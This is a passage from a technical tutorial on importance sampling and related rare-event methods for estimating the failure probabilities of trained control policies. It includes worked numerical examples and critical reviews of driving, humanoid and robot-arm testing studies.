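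In the one-sided example, the policy fails when a standard normal $X$ exceeds 4. Let $\rho$ be 10 percent, let the loss be $X$, and ignore sampling noise. The first round draws from $N(0,1)$, where the worst tenth of runs lie above 1.28 and average 1.755, so the next proposal is $N(1.755, 1)$. In the second round, the worst tenth lie above 3.04. Their plain average is 3.51, but runs that are more likely under the base distribution get larger weights, and the weighted average is 3.32. A quarter of the draws from $N(3.32,1)$ are real failures, so the third round uses the true threshold.

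| Round | Proposal | Temporary threshold | Chance of exceeding it under $p$ | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $N(0,1)$ | 1.28 | 1 in 10 | 1.755 |
| 2 | $N(1.755,1)$ | 3.04 | 1 in 840 | 3.32 |
| 3 | $N(3.32,1)$ | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 4.23 |

The final proposal, $N(4.23,1)$, has a relative variance per draw of 4.50, almost as low as with the best possible centre. With 1,000 runs in each round and 450 for the estimate, the tester reaches a relative error of about 10 percent in roughly 3,450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

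The weights in the refit are essential because without them the centre would move to 3.51, then 4.64, and steadily further outward in later rounds. The unweighted version is a well-known optimization method that suits searching for extreme failures but not estimating how often failures happen. Refitting the spread also requires care, since in this example it would shrink the spread to 0.22 and produce the thin-tailed proposal with infinite variance described earlier.

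To illustrate the method, de Boer and colleagues estimated the probability that the shortest path through a five-link network is longer than 2 when the link lengths are random and exponentially distributed. Over five rounds of 1,000 samples each, the threshold rose from 0.58 to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. The fit raised the mean lengths of the first two links from 0.25 and 0.4 to about 1.7 and 1.9, but hardly changed the third. A final 100,000 samples gave an estimate of $1.34 \times 10^{-5}$ with a relative error of 3 percent. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples to reach the same precision, and gave an estimate of $1.30 \times 10^{-5}$.

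### What the fit minimizes

Each refit looks for the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal $q^*$. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q^*(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q_\theta(X)] .$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the tester only needs to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q_\theta(X)]$. The negative of this quantity is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. Since $q^*$ is $p$ restricted to failures and divided by $\mu$, and the draws come from the current proposal $q_t$,

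$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q_\theta(X)] = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{L \ge c\}\log q_\theta(X)\big].$$

The unknown $\mu$ only rescales the expression, so it does not affect the best $\theta$. Replacing the expectation with a sum over runs, and $c$ with the temporary threshold, gives the weighted maximum likelihood of step 3.

The direction of the divergence matters because $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q)$ averages over failures. It becomes large if the proposal gives very little density to a common kind of failure, and infinite if it gives none. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$, averages over the proposal's draws, so it does not penalize a proposal for leaving out a failure region.

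In the two-sided example, the policy fails when $|X|$ exceeds 4. If the family includes normal distributions of any centre and spread, the best fit is $N(0, 4.23^2)$, which is wide enough to reach both sides. Its relative variance is about 17.5 per draw, compared with $10^{15}$ for $N(4,1)$, so 1,750 draws give a 10 percent relative error. An equal mixture of $N(4.23,1)$ and $N(-4.23,1)$ would need only 450 draws for the same error.

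If the spread must stay at 1, the failures on the two sides cancel out when the centre is fitted, so the best fit is $N(0,1)$, which is plain Monte Carlo. The temporary threshold then stays at about 1.64, the level that $|X|$ exceeds in a tenth of runs, and the loop never reaches 4.

### A large test on driving policies

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) reported an early large application to trained policies in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. The policy under test drove one car, and a neural network trained on recorded traffic drove the other five. A scenario consisted of the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 weights of the neural network, for a total of about 500 dimensions. The score was the shortest time to collision during the run, so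 lower scores meant more danger.

For a policy that drove mainly by lidar, they reported that their method found 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. The table gives their estimates per million runs, with standard errors.

| Time to collision at or below | Plain Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | Plain Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs | Fitted proposal, 100,000 runs |
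|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Based on the standard errors, the fitted proposal reduced the variance 2.5-fold and 4.4-fold at the two strictest thresholds but did not reduce it at 0.20. Its estimates are below the 1.3-million-run baseline at three of the four thresholds, by about 2.5 combined standard errors at 0.19. This could be due to chance, but under-coverage would also make the estimates too low.

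The comparison also leaves out the runs used to fit the proposal. With the reported settings of 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, fitting took 500,000 runs, in addition to the 100,000 used for the estimate. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had standard errors of about 5, 12, 47 and 56 per million, smaller than those of the fitted proposal in every row. If a proposal reduces the variance by a factor $r$ and takes $F$ runs to fit, it saves runs only when the estimate uses more than $F/(r-1)$ runs. With 500,000 fitting runs, this threshold is about 33,000 runs for a 16-fold reduction and 500,000 for a 2-fold one.

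The trade-off between simulation time and variance was better for a second policy, which drove from camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the faster policy, cut the fitting to 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and used 50,000 runs for the estimate. The variance was 4 to 8 times lower than with plain Monte Carlo at the three strictest thresholds, but the estimates at all four thresholds were below those from 50,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. At one threshold, importance sampling gave 190 ± 31 per million and plain Monte Carlo gave 432 ± 90. Without a longer baseline run for this policy, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the true value.

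To keep the weights stable, they severely restricted the proposal. It could move the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01 and could not change the covariance. Starting positions, angles and speeds had a Beta(2,2) base distribution, and the proposal could use Beta parameters from 1.5 to 7. The variance can still be infinite within these limits. Near the lower end of a starting variable's range, $p^2/q$ behaves like $x^{3-a}$ for a proposal with first parameter $a$, so its integral diverges if $a$ is 4 or more and failures occur arbitrarily close to that end.

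### A graded score and a flexible family

The method requires a loss that distinguishes near misses from safe runs. If each run only passes or fails and the first 1,000 all pass, every run ties for worst, and refitting to all of them gives back the base distribution. One remedy for pass-or-fail outcomes is to learn from weaker versions of the policy, which fail more often.

The loss must also rise as scenarios approach each kind of failure. Suppose the drone in the two-sided example wobbles more as gusts from the right get stronger, but shows no sign of trouble in gusts from the left until it tips over at $-4$. Almost all of the worst runs in the first round will then have gusts from the right, and the loop will end at $N(4.23,1)$, missing half of the failure probability. The KL divergence would penalize this heavily because it averages over all failures, but the fit uses only the scenarios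 in the sample.

The choice of score can also favour one kind of failure. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so a sideswipe produced a lower value than a front or rear collision. Their strictest thresholds therefore selected many sideswipes.

To cover several failure regions, the family must be able to put density on all of them. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work on driving tests used families with a single peak. Its method trains a neural network to classify scenarios as safe or dangerous, then finds the most likely scenario that the network classifies as dangerous. It excludes everything beyond a plane through that point and repeats the search for dangerous scenarios until none are left. The proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on these points. It needed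 43 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo to reach a 10 percent relative error. But the classifier must be trained on examples that already include dangerous cases, and the mixture has no component for a region the classifier has missed.

### Low-rank mixtures

A mixture can cover several regions, but in many dimensions it has too many parameters to fit. The covariance matrix of a single normal distribution in 200 dimensions has 20,100 free entries. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) fitted mixtures of eight normals to the worst 2,000 of 10,000 runs in each round. With full covariance matrices, the cross-entropy method's estimates were on average at least 99.7 percent too low in each of the paper's five problems, which had 40 to 202 dimensions.

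The alternative assumes that each component varies freely in only a few directions and has equal, independent noise in all the others. The covariance is then $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$, where $W$ has one column for each free direction. With eight such directions, a covariance in 200 dimensions has about 1,600 parameters. With 30,000 runs on each of four problems with known formulas or simple dynamics, the average error fell to between 0.1 and 2.4 percent. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs would have had a relative error of nearly 20 percent.

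The fifth problem was closer to a test of a control system. A simulated F-16 had to recover from a dive while its sensors drifted. It could fail by hitting the ground or by stalling. The full-covariance mixtures produced only stalls. The low-rank mixture produced both kinds of failure, but its estimates were still 49 percent too low on average and varied widely between trials. The failure probability was about 6 in 10,000, so plain Monte Carlo with the same 69,000 runs would have had a relative error of about 15 percent and no bias.

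### Surrogate-guided proposals

When each run takes a lot of time or compute, the tester can train a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the loss. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted loss for each scenario and the uncertainty of that prediction. From these they calculate $\pi(x)$, the probability that scenario $x$ is a failure given the runs so far. The proposal is a smoothed version of $p(x)\,\pi(x)^{0.97}$, mixed with a shrinking share of draws from the base distribution. Each new batch of runs improves both the surrogate and the proposal.

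The runs used for fitting also count towards the estimate, so fitting needs no extra runs. The method first estimates how often the surrogate predicts failure, using a large number of predictions that each take little compute. It then corrects this estimate by adding the weighted average difference between the actual and predicted outcomes in the real runs.

One test case was a steel shaft under bending and twisting loads, with five random inputs and a failure probability of $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$. The estimate was close to that value after fewer than 100 runs. In a two-dimensional test, the first five runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run.

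With so few runs, the result depends mostly on the surrogate. If the surrogate predicts every real outcome correctly, the correction is zero, even if no run has reached another failure region. Renganathan and Booth prove that the base draws will eventually reach every region. But base draws make up at most 30 percent of the draws after the initial runs, so a test of a few hundred runs would usually miss an unsuspected region whose probability is 1 in 100,000. An exponent smaller than 0.97 would put more draws where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. The earlier square-root argument also applies, with $\pi$ in place of the failure chance $f$. If $\pi$ is well calibrated, $p\sqrt{\pi}$ minimizes the expected variance of a one-off estimate.

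Their tests had two to five inputs. They acknowledge that Gaussian processes and the smoothing step scale poorly with the number of inputs, and that the method does not directly handle discrete inputs.

### Geometry-informed proposals

If the inputs are normal and one kind of failure dominates, the tester can use the shape of the failure region directly. In *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) first search for the most likely failing scenario and measure how the boundary between safe and failing scenarios curves there. Each draw starts at a random point on a quadratic approximation to that boundary. It then moves an exponentially distributed distance, either into the failure region with probability $w$ or towards the safe side with probability $1-w$.

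In one dimension, with the boundary at 4, the inward part is the earlier shifted exponential with mean 1/4. The draws on the safe side cover the failures that the exponential would miss if the true boundary were slightly below 4. Because of these draws, the relative variance per draw is about $1/w-1$ when the approximation is good, which is 1 for $w = 0.5$ and 0.11 for $w = 0.9$.

In an example about large losses on a share portfolio, the variance was about 10 times lower with $w=0.5$, and 40 times lower with $w=0.9$, than with a normal distribution centred on the most likely failure. Like Kruse and colleagues before them, Wang and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method with a full covariance matrix severely underestimated the probability in high dimensions.

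The method needs a single dominant failure point, a smooth boundary near it, and the boundary's second derivatives. The boundary may not be smooth in a simulator where a robot's foot either slips or grips, and many simulators do not provide derivatives.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation climbs a similar ladder of thresholds $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_K = c$ without fitting a proposal or using importance weights. It writes the failure probability as a product of larger ones:

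$$P(L>c) = P(L>c_1)\prod_{k=1}^{K-1} P(L>c_{k+1} \mid L>c_k).$$

The tester starts with ordinary runs and sets $c_1$ so that, say, the worst 10 percent exceed it. Each of those scenarios starts a Markov chain, which repeatedly makes a small random change to the scenario and runs the policy again. The chain keeps the change only if the loss stays above $c_1$, and otherwise repeats the old scenario. If the changes preserve the base distribution, the chains produce scenarios from the base distribution conditional on $L>c_1$. The tester then sets $c_2$ so that the worst tenth of these exceed it, and repeats the process. For standard normal inputs in any number of dimensions, one such change replaces $x$ with $\sqrt{1-b^2}\,x + bz$, where $z$ is a fresh standard normal draw and $b$ is between 0 and 1.

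A failure probability of 1 in 31,600 can be split into four levels with probability 1 in 10 and a last one with probability about 1 in 3. If the samples at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be approximately the sum of $(1-p_k)/(Np_k)$ over the levels, or about $38/N$, where $p_k$ is the probability at level $k$ and $N$ is the number of runs per level. A relative error of 10 percent would then take about 3,800 runs per level, or 19,000 in total. The scenarios in a chain resemble one another, so the method needs more runs in practice. The total grows roughly with the square of $\log(1/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the failure probability, so a 1-in-a-billion failure would take about 73,000 runs, again assuming independence.

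The cross-entropy method needed only about 3,450 runs in the one-dimensional example, where the normal family fits well. Subset simulation is better when a scenario has hundreds or thousands of inputs and no simple family matches the failures, because it avoids density ratios that multiply across dimensions. It is less suitable when each run takes a great deal of time or computation. Kruse and colleagues also tested a method that uses Markov chains to move samples through successively harder thresholds before fitting a proposal. With low-rank mixtures, it took two to five times as many runs as the cross-entropy method.

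Splitting applies the same idea within a rollout. When a run reaches an intermediate threshold, the tester copies its state and continues each copy with new random numbers. This suits simulators that can save and restore their state.

Subset simulation still requires a graded loss, and it can miss a failure region as the threshold rises. In the example where only gusts from the right produce a warning, nearly all the chains start on the right. A chain of small changes can't cross the safe region between right and left gusts, because it rejects every scenario below the current threshold. The estimate then settles near half the true probability, as it does with the cross-entropy method.

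## Learning where failures lie from weaker versions of the policy

Using successively harder thresholds doesn't work if a test records only pass or fail and every initial rollout passes. But the policy failed more often earlier in its training, and its developer usually has a record of those failures. Uesato and colleagues train a failure predictor on that record and use it to choose the test scenarios.

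The cross-entropy method can sometimes work even when the outcome is only pass or fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to the errors that language models still make on benchmarks where they score almost perfectly, because those errors concentrate in part of the space of test parameters. The method still needs some errors in its early rounds. The paper gives $pf$ as the best proposal, where $f$ is the chance of an error, which is correct only if the same test always has the same outcome. Otherwise, by the square-root rule, the best proposal is proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$.

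### From training failures to an estimate

The method of Uesato and colleagues has five steps.

1. Collect episodes from the policy's training, with the scenario and the outcome of each.
2. Train a classifier $\hat f(x)$ on these episodes to predict the chance of failure in scenario $x$.
3. Draw scenarios from the base distribution $p$ and keep each one with probability $\hat f(x)^a$, where $a$ is a tuning exponent, until there are $N$ of them.
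4. Run the final policy once in each kept scenario $X_i$, and let $C_i$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
5. Draw a separate, much larger set of $M$ scenarios $X'_j$ from $p$ and average $\hat f^a$ over them, without running the policy.

The estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat\mu = \hat K \cdot \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{C_i}{\hat f(X_i)^a}, \qquad \hat K = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \hat f(X'_j)^a .$$

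The square-root rule corresponds to $a = 1/2$. The kept scenarios have density $p\hat f^a/K$, where $K$ is the true average of $\hat f^a$ under $p$, so the first average has expected value $\mu/K$. The two samples are independent, so multiplying the first average by $\hat K$ gives an unbiased estimate of $\mu$, as long as $\hat f$ is positive wherever the policy can fail.

An error in $\hat K$ scales the whole estimate, but the tester can reduce this error by sampling more scenarios, since each needs only one evaluation of the classifier. The third step also needs a fast classifier. If $K$ is 0.005, the tester keeps one scenario in 200, so each run of the policy requires 200 evaluations of the classifier.

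Reusing episodes from training saves the tester many runs. *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) points out that studies of automated driving mostly used more runs to build the proposal than to estimate the risk, in one case 40,000 compared with 2,928. It suggests building the proposal on one model of the system and estimating the risk on another. Uesato and colleagues instead reuse episodes that the developer has already run in training. Either way, the tester assumes that the model or weaker policy used to build the proposal fails in much the same scenarios as the system under test.

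### Why the scale of the predictor doesn't matter

A predictor trained on weaker versions will usually overestimate how often the final policy fails. This does no harm if it overestimates by the same factor everywhere. Multiplying $\hat f$ by a constant multiplies $\hat f^a$ and $K$ by the same factor, so the proposal $p\hat f^a/K$ and all the weights stay the same. The constant changes only the number of scenarios the tester must screen.

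The shape of $\hat f$, meaning the ratios between its values in different scenarios, does matter. In the earlier two-class example, 99 percent of scenarios had a failure chance of 0.0001 and the other 1 percent had a failure chance of 0.04. If the weaker versions failed ten times as often in both classes, the predictor would give the same proposal as the true failure chances, and the tester would need 3.5 times fewer runs than with plain Monte Carlo. If they failed ten times as often in risky scenarios but 500 times as often in ordinary ones, the proposal would draw ordinary scenarios too often, and the reduction in runs would fall to about 2-fold.

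This penalty is mild for a predictor that misjudges the relative danger of the two classes by a factor of 50. The square root reduces such errors, and both classes still get a reasonable share of the draws. The penalty is much larger when the predictor gives a near-zero chance of failure to scenarios where the policy does fail.

### The 2018 experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated driving policy and on the humanoid policy, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 training episodes. They measured how quickly each method found a single failure and how many runs it needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, 95 percent of the time.

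| Policy | Runs to estimate, plain Monte Carlo | Runs to estimate, with predictor | Saving in estimation | Saving in finding one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 15-fold | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold | 3,100-fold |

The plain Monte Carlo figure for the humanoid is about what random variation in the number of failures would produce. A test of 510,000 runs has 4.6 failures on average, but about 5 percent of such tests have at most one, so their estimates are off by more than a factor of three.

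With the predictor, the humanoid test took a twentieth as many episodes as training. But plain Monte Carlo would need about 11 million episodes to reach a relative error of 10 percent. If the predictor saved the same proportion of episodes relative to plain Monte Carlo as it did in the test, it would still need about 320,000, slightly more than training took.

The larger savings in the last column apply only to debugging, where a tester needs to find just one failure and can keep running the scenarios that look most dangerous. The 3,100-fold saving for the humanoid means that the search took about 35 episodes on average instead of 110,000. It also suggests that even the most dangerous-looking poses led to a fall only about 3 percent of the time. If so, the outcome is still mostly random once the starting pose is fixed, which limits how much the choice of starting poses can reduce the estimate's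 variance.

Plain Monte Carlo could not rank 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Taking the latest version is not a safe alternative, because robustness did not improve steadily over training.

### If the final policy fails somewhere new

The method relies on the final policy failing in much the same scenarios as the weaker versions. Training works against this assumption because it is meant to remove the failures that occur during training.

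Suppose weaker versions of a driving policy crashed on icy bends, which are 1 percent of scenarios, and further training has completely fixed this. The final policy crashes whenever it meets an unusual road marking, which appears in one scenario in 10,000. The predictor still assigns a failure probability of 0.25 to icy bends and $10^{-8}$ to everything else. Under the square-root rule, 98 percent of the draws are icy bends, and the road marking appears in only one draw in 510,000.

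A test of 15,000 runs has a 3 percent chance of including a crash, so the estimated crash rate is usually zero. When a test includes one crash, the estimate is 34 times too high. A plain Monte Carlo test of the same length would have a 78 percent chance of including at least one crash.

A partial fix is more misleading. If the final policy still crashes on one icy bend in 500, the same test will typically record about 29 crashes, all on ice. The estimate will be about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with an apparent relative error of 18 percent, but the true value is $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, six times higher. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of the same problem for language models, where an estimate can collapse even though the proposal produces more failures.

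Uesato and colleagues answer this concern by pointing out that a tester can run plain Monte Carlo in parallel. If each method gets half the runs, a useless predictor at most doubles the number of runs needed. This limits the waste, but the estimate can still miss rare failures. If the humanoid's failures had all been new, 7,500 plain runs would have had only a 7 percent chance of including one. Their results support the assumption for the two policies they tested, since a predictor that pointed to the wrong scenarios could not have saved so many runs.

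### Later tests of the assumption

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained similar predictors for policies that park a car, control a humanoid and drive from camera images. These classifiers were weak. On held-out training episodes, the parking classifier caught 17 percent of the failures, and only 24 percent of the scenarios it flagged were failures. The driving classifier did about as badly, and the humanoid classifier did somewhat better.

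Even so, the classifiers were useful for finding failures. Biagiola and Tonella used them to pick the scenarios with the highest predicted chance of failure from large random pools. When they ran these scenarios, an average of 13 in 100 failed in parking and 5 in 100 in driving, compared with about 1 in 100 in random testing. For the humanoid, about 1 in 100 failed with either method.

They then trained new policies in easier environments, so that the final policies would no longer fail where they had failed during training. In parking and the humanoid task, rerunning the old failures was no better than random testing. A search guided by a pass-or-fail classifier did better, finding about 3 failing scenarios per 100 in each task, so the training data was still informative. When the search instead used a predictor of how close each training episode came to failure, it found 3, 12 and 10 per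 100 in the three tasks. That predictor requires a graded loss, which a pass-or-fail test does not provide.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It took scenarios from the training logs of three such policies and reran them with the final version of each policy. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's failure rates.

| Task | Scenarios rerun | Old failures that now pass | Old passes that now fail | Share of current failures that passed before |
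|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | about 30 percent |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | about 58 percent |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | about 44 percent |

A large share of the final policies' failures were therefore in scenarios that an earlier version had passed. This share overstates how much the set of failing scenarios changed between versions, because each label comes from a single run. A policy that fails a scenario half the time can easily pass it in one run and fail it in the next.

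Predictors trained on the old outcomes still ranked the new failures better than chance, even though the labels had changed. A simple neural network gave a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen pass 68 to 71 percent of the time. The method of Xu and colleagues did so 80 to 83 percent of the time. It learns from the training log how an episode unfolds step by step, then simulates an episode for each new scenario.

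Predictions were less reliable for kinds of scenario missing from the training data. When the car had to park in spaces that were never its target in training, the simple network ranked failures correctly 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The step-by-step method did so 63 percent of the time.

These experiments tested failure search, which needs only a good ranking. An estimate also depends on the ratios between the scores, and Xu and colleagues caution that their scores need not be calibrated probabilities. A predictor can rank most failures well and still assign almost no probability to one type of failure. Searches that reward variety may help reveal such gaps. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) found more distinct failures by searching for scenarios that were both dangerous and varied, although the humanoid task remained difficult.

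### A 2026 study on robots

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, from Tsinghua University and the company Dense-AI, keeps its predictor more up to date. It trains a small neural network, the criticality model, on rollouts of the policy being improved, and gets new labels from further rollouts after each round of training. The model's score $\kappa(s)$ ranks candidate scenarios by risk but is not a calibrated probability.

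In the main test, a simulated four-legged Go2 robot walks over ground with bumps and hollows. At each step, the sampler chooses one of 10,000 combinations of position, size and height. The base distribution $p$ is uniform over this set, and the proposal is

$$q(s) = 0.99\,\frac{\kappa(s)}{\kappa_{\text{total}}} + 0.01\,p(s),$$

where $\kappa_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the scores of all 10,000 combinations.

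If no candidate scores above 0.3, the sampler draws from the base distribution for that step. The estimator is the plain average of $W_iC_i$ over all rollouts, where $C_i$ is 1 for a failure and $W_i$ is the product of the ratios $p/q$ over every step of the rollout.

Because of the uniform part, even a candidate with a score of zero is drawn at least a hundredth as often as under the base distribution, so no single ratio can exceed 100. But a test run can last 30 steps, so the product of the ratios has no useful bound.

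The baseline policy's failure rate, estimated from 119,990 rollouts, was $3.58 \times 10^{-4}$. After six rounds of training, a system that switches between the old policy and a specialist for risky moments had a failure rate of $2.43 \times 10^{-4}$. Switching to the specialist at a lower risk score reduced this to $1.47 \times 10^{-4}$ without further training.

The proposal clearly produced more failures. Of 119,920 matched rollouts, the baseline failed and the final system succeeded in 681, and the reverse happened in 335. In the same number of plain Monte Carlo rollouts, the baseline would have failed only about 43 times. But the paper does not report how much the variance fell, and it cautions that the reduction can't be assumed from the form of the proposal. Plain Monte Carlo would have estimated the baseline's failure rate with a relative error of about 15 percent and the final system's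 with about 24 percent, which is small enough to distinguish the two rates.

The same criticality model selects the training scenarios, determines when the specialist takes over, and guides the test. If it scores one type of failure too low, training will include few examples of that failure, the specialist may not take over when needed, and the test may undersample it. The remaining failures would then tend to be those the test is worst at finding, which could make the improvement look larger than it is. A separately trained predictor, or a plain Monte Carlo test of the final system, would help check this.

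The researchers also tested a real robot arm that places a banana on a plate, using 50 weighted trials. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15 percent (95 percent interval about 6 to 17 percent) to 3.72 percent (about 1 to 7 percent). The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.44, meaning the 50 trials were about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones.

That number alone makes the test look worse than it may have been. Fifty plain trials at the baseline's failure rate would have given a wider interval, about 2 to 20 percent, and large weights do no harm in trials where the arm succeeds. But the intervals come from resampling the same 50 trials, so they cannot reflect a type of failure that none of those trials included. They also leave out uncertainty about the criticality model, which for this task learned from 99 episodes, with no held-out data to check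 its predictions.

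## Changing the sampling at every step of a long episode

A policy can fail from an ordinary start if enough goes wrong along the way. A drone that survives any single gust may tip over after five in the same direction, and a car may hit the vehicle ahead only if its camera misses that vehicle for twenty frames in a row. Choosing the starting conditions does little to produce such failures, so the tester has to change the sampling at every step. The best change depends on what has already happened in the episode.

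### The weight of a whole rollout

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, set up the problem as follows. At step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, and a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust or a sensor error, comes from a distribution $d(x_t \mid s_t)$. The policy receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the simulator moves to the next state. Let $g(o_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t)$ be the joint density of these three results, given the current state and the disturbance. A rollout $\tau$ of $T$ steps then has the density

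$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t \mid s_t)\;g(o_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t).$$

The tester replaces $d$ with a step proposal $q(x_t \mid s_t)$ and leaves everything else alone. The starting distribution and $g$, which covers the sensors, the policy and the simulator's dynamics, are the same in both densities, so they cancel:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)} .$$

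The tester therefore needs formulas only for the two disturbance distributions. The policy and the simulator can be black boxes, as long as the simulator accepts disturbances that the tester supplies.

### How the weights grow

The second moments of independent steps multiply, as those of independent coordinates did earlier. A second moment of 1.1 per step grows to $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, over 100 steps and to $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, over 200. A tester reaches about 1.1 per step by raising the chance of a disturbance from 1 percent to 11 percent, or by shifting the mean of a normal disturbance by 0.31 standard deviations. In the normal case, half of all 100-step rollouts have a weight below 0.009, even though the average weight is 1.

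Only the weights of failing rollouts enter the estimate, so this growth does not always matter. If failures require many disturbances, the failing rollouts tend to have small weights. The growth is harmful when it comes from steps that, like the irrelevant coordinates, have no effect on the outcome. If only five of 100 steps affect the outcome, the other 95 multiply the second moment by about 8,600.

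*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an extreme example. A simulated car follows another for 100 steps and has to brake when the other stops. At each step the obstacle detector may miss the car in front, and a crash requires a long series of misses. Innes and Ramamoorthy's first proposal made the detector miss half the time at every step. Of 100 runs, 77 crashed, and the estimated crash probability was $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$ with a standard error of about 18 percent. With 1,000 runs, the estimate was 18,000 times higher.

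They then trained a proposal that depended on the distance between the cars. It left the detector almost unchanged at safe distances and made it miss more often as the gap closed. Only 52 of 100 runs crashed, but the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-15}$, which is 33 orders of magnitude higher than the previous one. Its standard error was about three quarters of its value, so it is rough. Nobody knows the true probability, since plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs.

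For a detector that is right 99 percent of the time, the constant proposal has a second moment of 1.96 per step, or about $10^{29}$ over 100 steps. Yet no single step's ratio exceeds 2, so limiting the ratio at each step would not have helped.

### The zero-variance step proposal

Let $V(s)$ be the failure probability of state $s$, meaning the chance that a rollout now in $s$ will end in failure if it continues under the base distribution. Suppose that the state and the disturbance together determine the next state $s'$. Then $V(s)$ is the average of $V(s')$ over the possible disturbances,

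$$V(s) = \sum_x d(x \mid s)\,V(s').$$

The best step proposal multiplies each disturbance's base probability by the failure probability of the state it leads to, and divides by that of the current state:

$$q^*(x \mid s) = d(x \mid s)\,\frac{V(s')}{V(s)} .$$

These probabilities sum to 1 because of the previous equation. Each step's ratio $d/q^*$ is $V(s_t)/V(s_{t+1})$, so all the intermediate values cancel from the weight:

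$$w(\tau) = \frac{V(s_1)}{V(s_2)}\cdot\frac{V(s_2)}{V(s_3)}\cdots\frac{V(s_T)}{V(s_{T+1})} = \frac{V(s_1)}{V(s_{T+1})} .$$

The proposal never moves to a state from which failure is impossible. Every rollout therefore ends in failure, where $V = 1$, and has weight $V(s_1)$, the exact probability of failure from that starting state. If the starting state is random, the tester must also draw it in proportion to $p(s_1)V(s_1)$ to remove all the variance.

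*Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting* (L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, 2008) states the result for losses that build up during the episode. Here $V$ is the expected future loss, and the tester adds the current step's loss to $V(s')$. For CVaR, the tester can let $V$ be the expected excess of the final loss over the VaR. In every version, the state must include whatever affects the outcome, such as the time left and the loss so far.

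Some randomness may remain outside the tester's control, for example in the simulator's dynamics. Zero variance is then out of reach, but the Cauchy-Schwarz argument still gives the best proposal if the tester works backwards from the last step. Let $M(s)$ be the smallest second moment that any proposal can achieve from state $s$. The best step proposal is proportional to

$$d(x \mid s)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[M(s') \mid s, x]} .$$

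For a single-step episode, this formula is the earlier square-root rule. If the tester controls all the randomness, $M = V^2$ and the formula reduces to $q^*$.

### A three-step example

Suppose an episode has three steps, each disturbed with probability 0.01, and the policy fails if at least two are disturbed. The failure probability is $3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 = 2.98 \times 10^{-4}$. After a disturbance at the first step, the policy fails if either remaining step is disturbed, which has probability $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$. The ideal chance of a disturbance at the first step is therefore $0.01 \times 0.0199 / 0.000298 \approx 0.67$. The same calculation gives the other rows.

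| Situation | Failure probability $V$ | Ideal chance of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.000298 | 0.67 |
| Step 2, after a disturbance | 0.0199 | 0.50 |
| Step 2, after none | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Step 3, after one disturbance | 0.01 | 1 |
| Step 3, after two disturbances | 1 | 0.01 |

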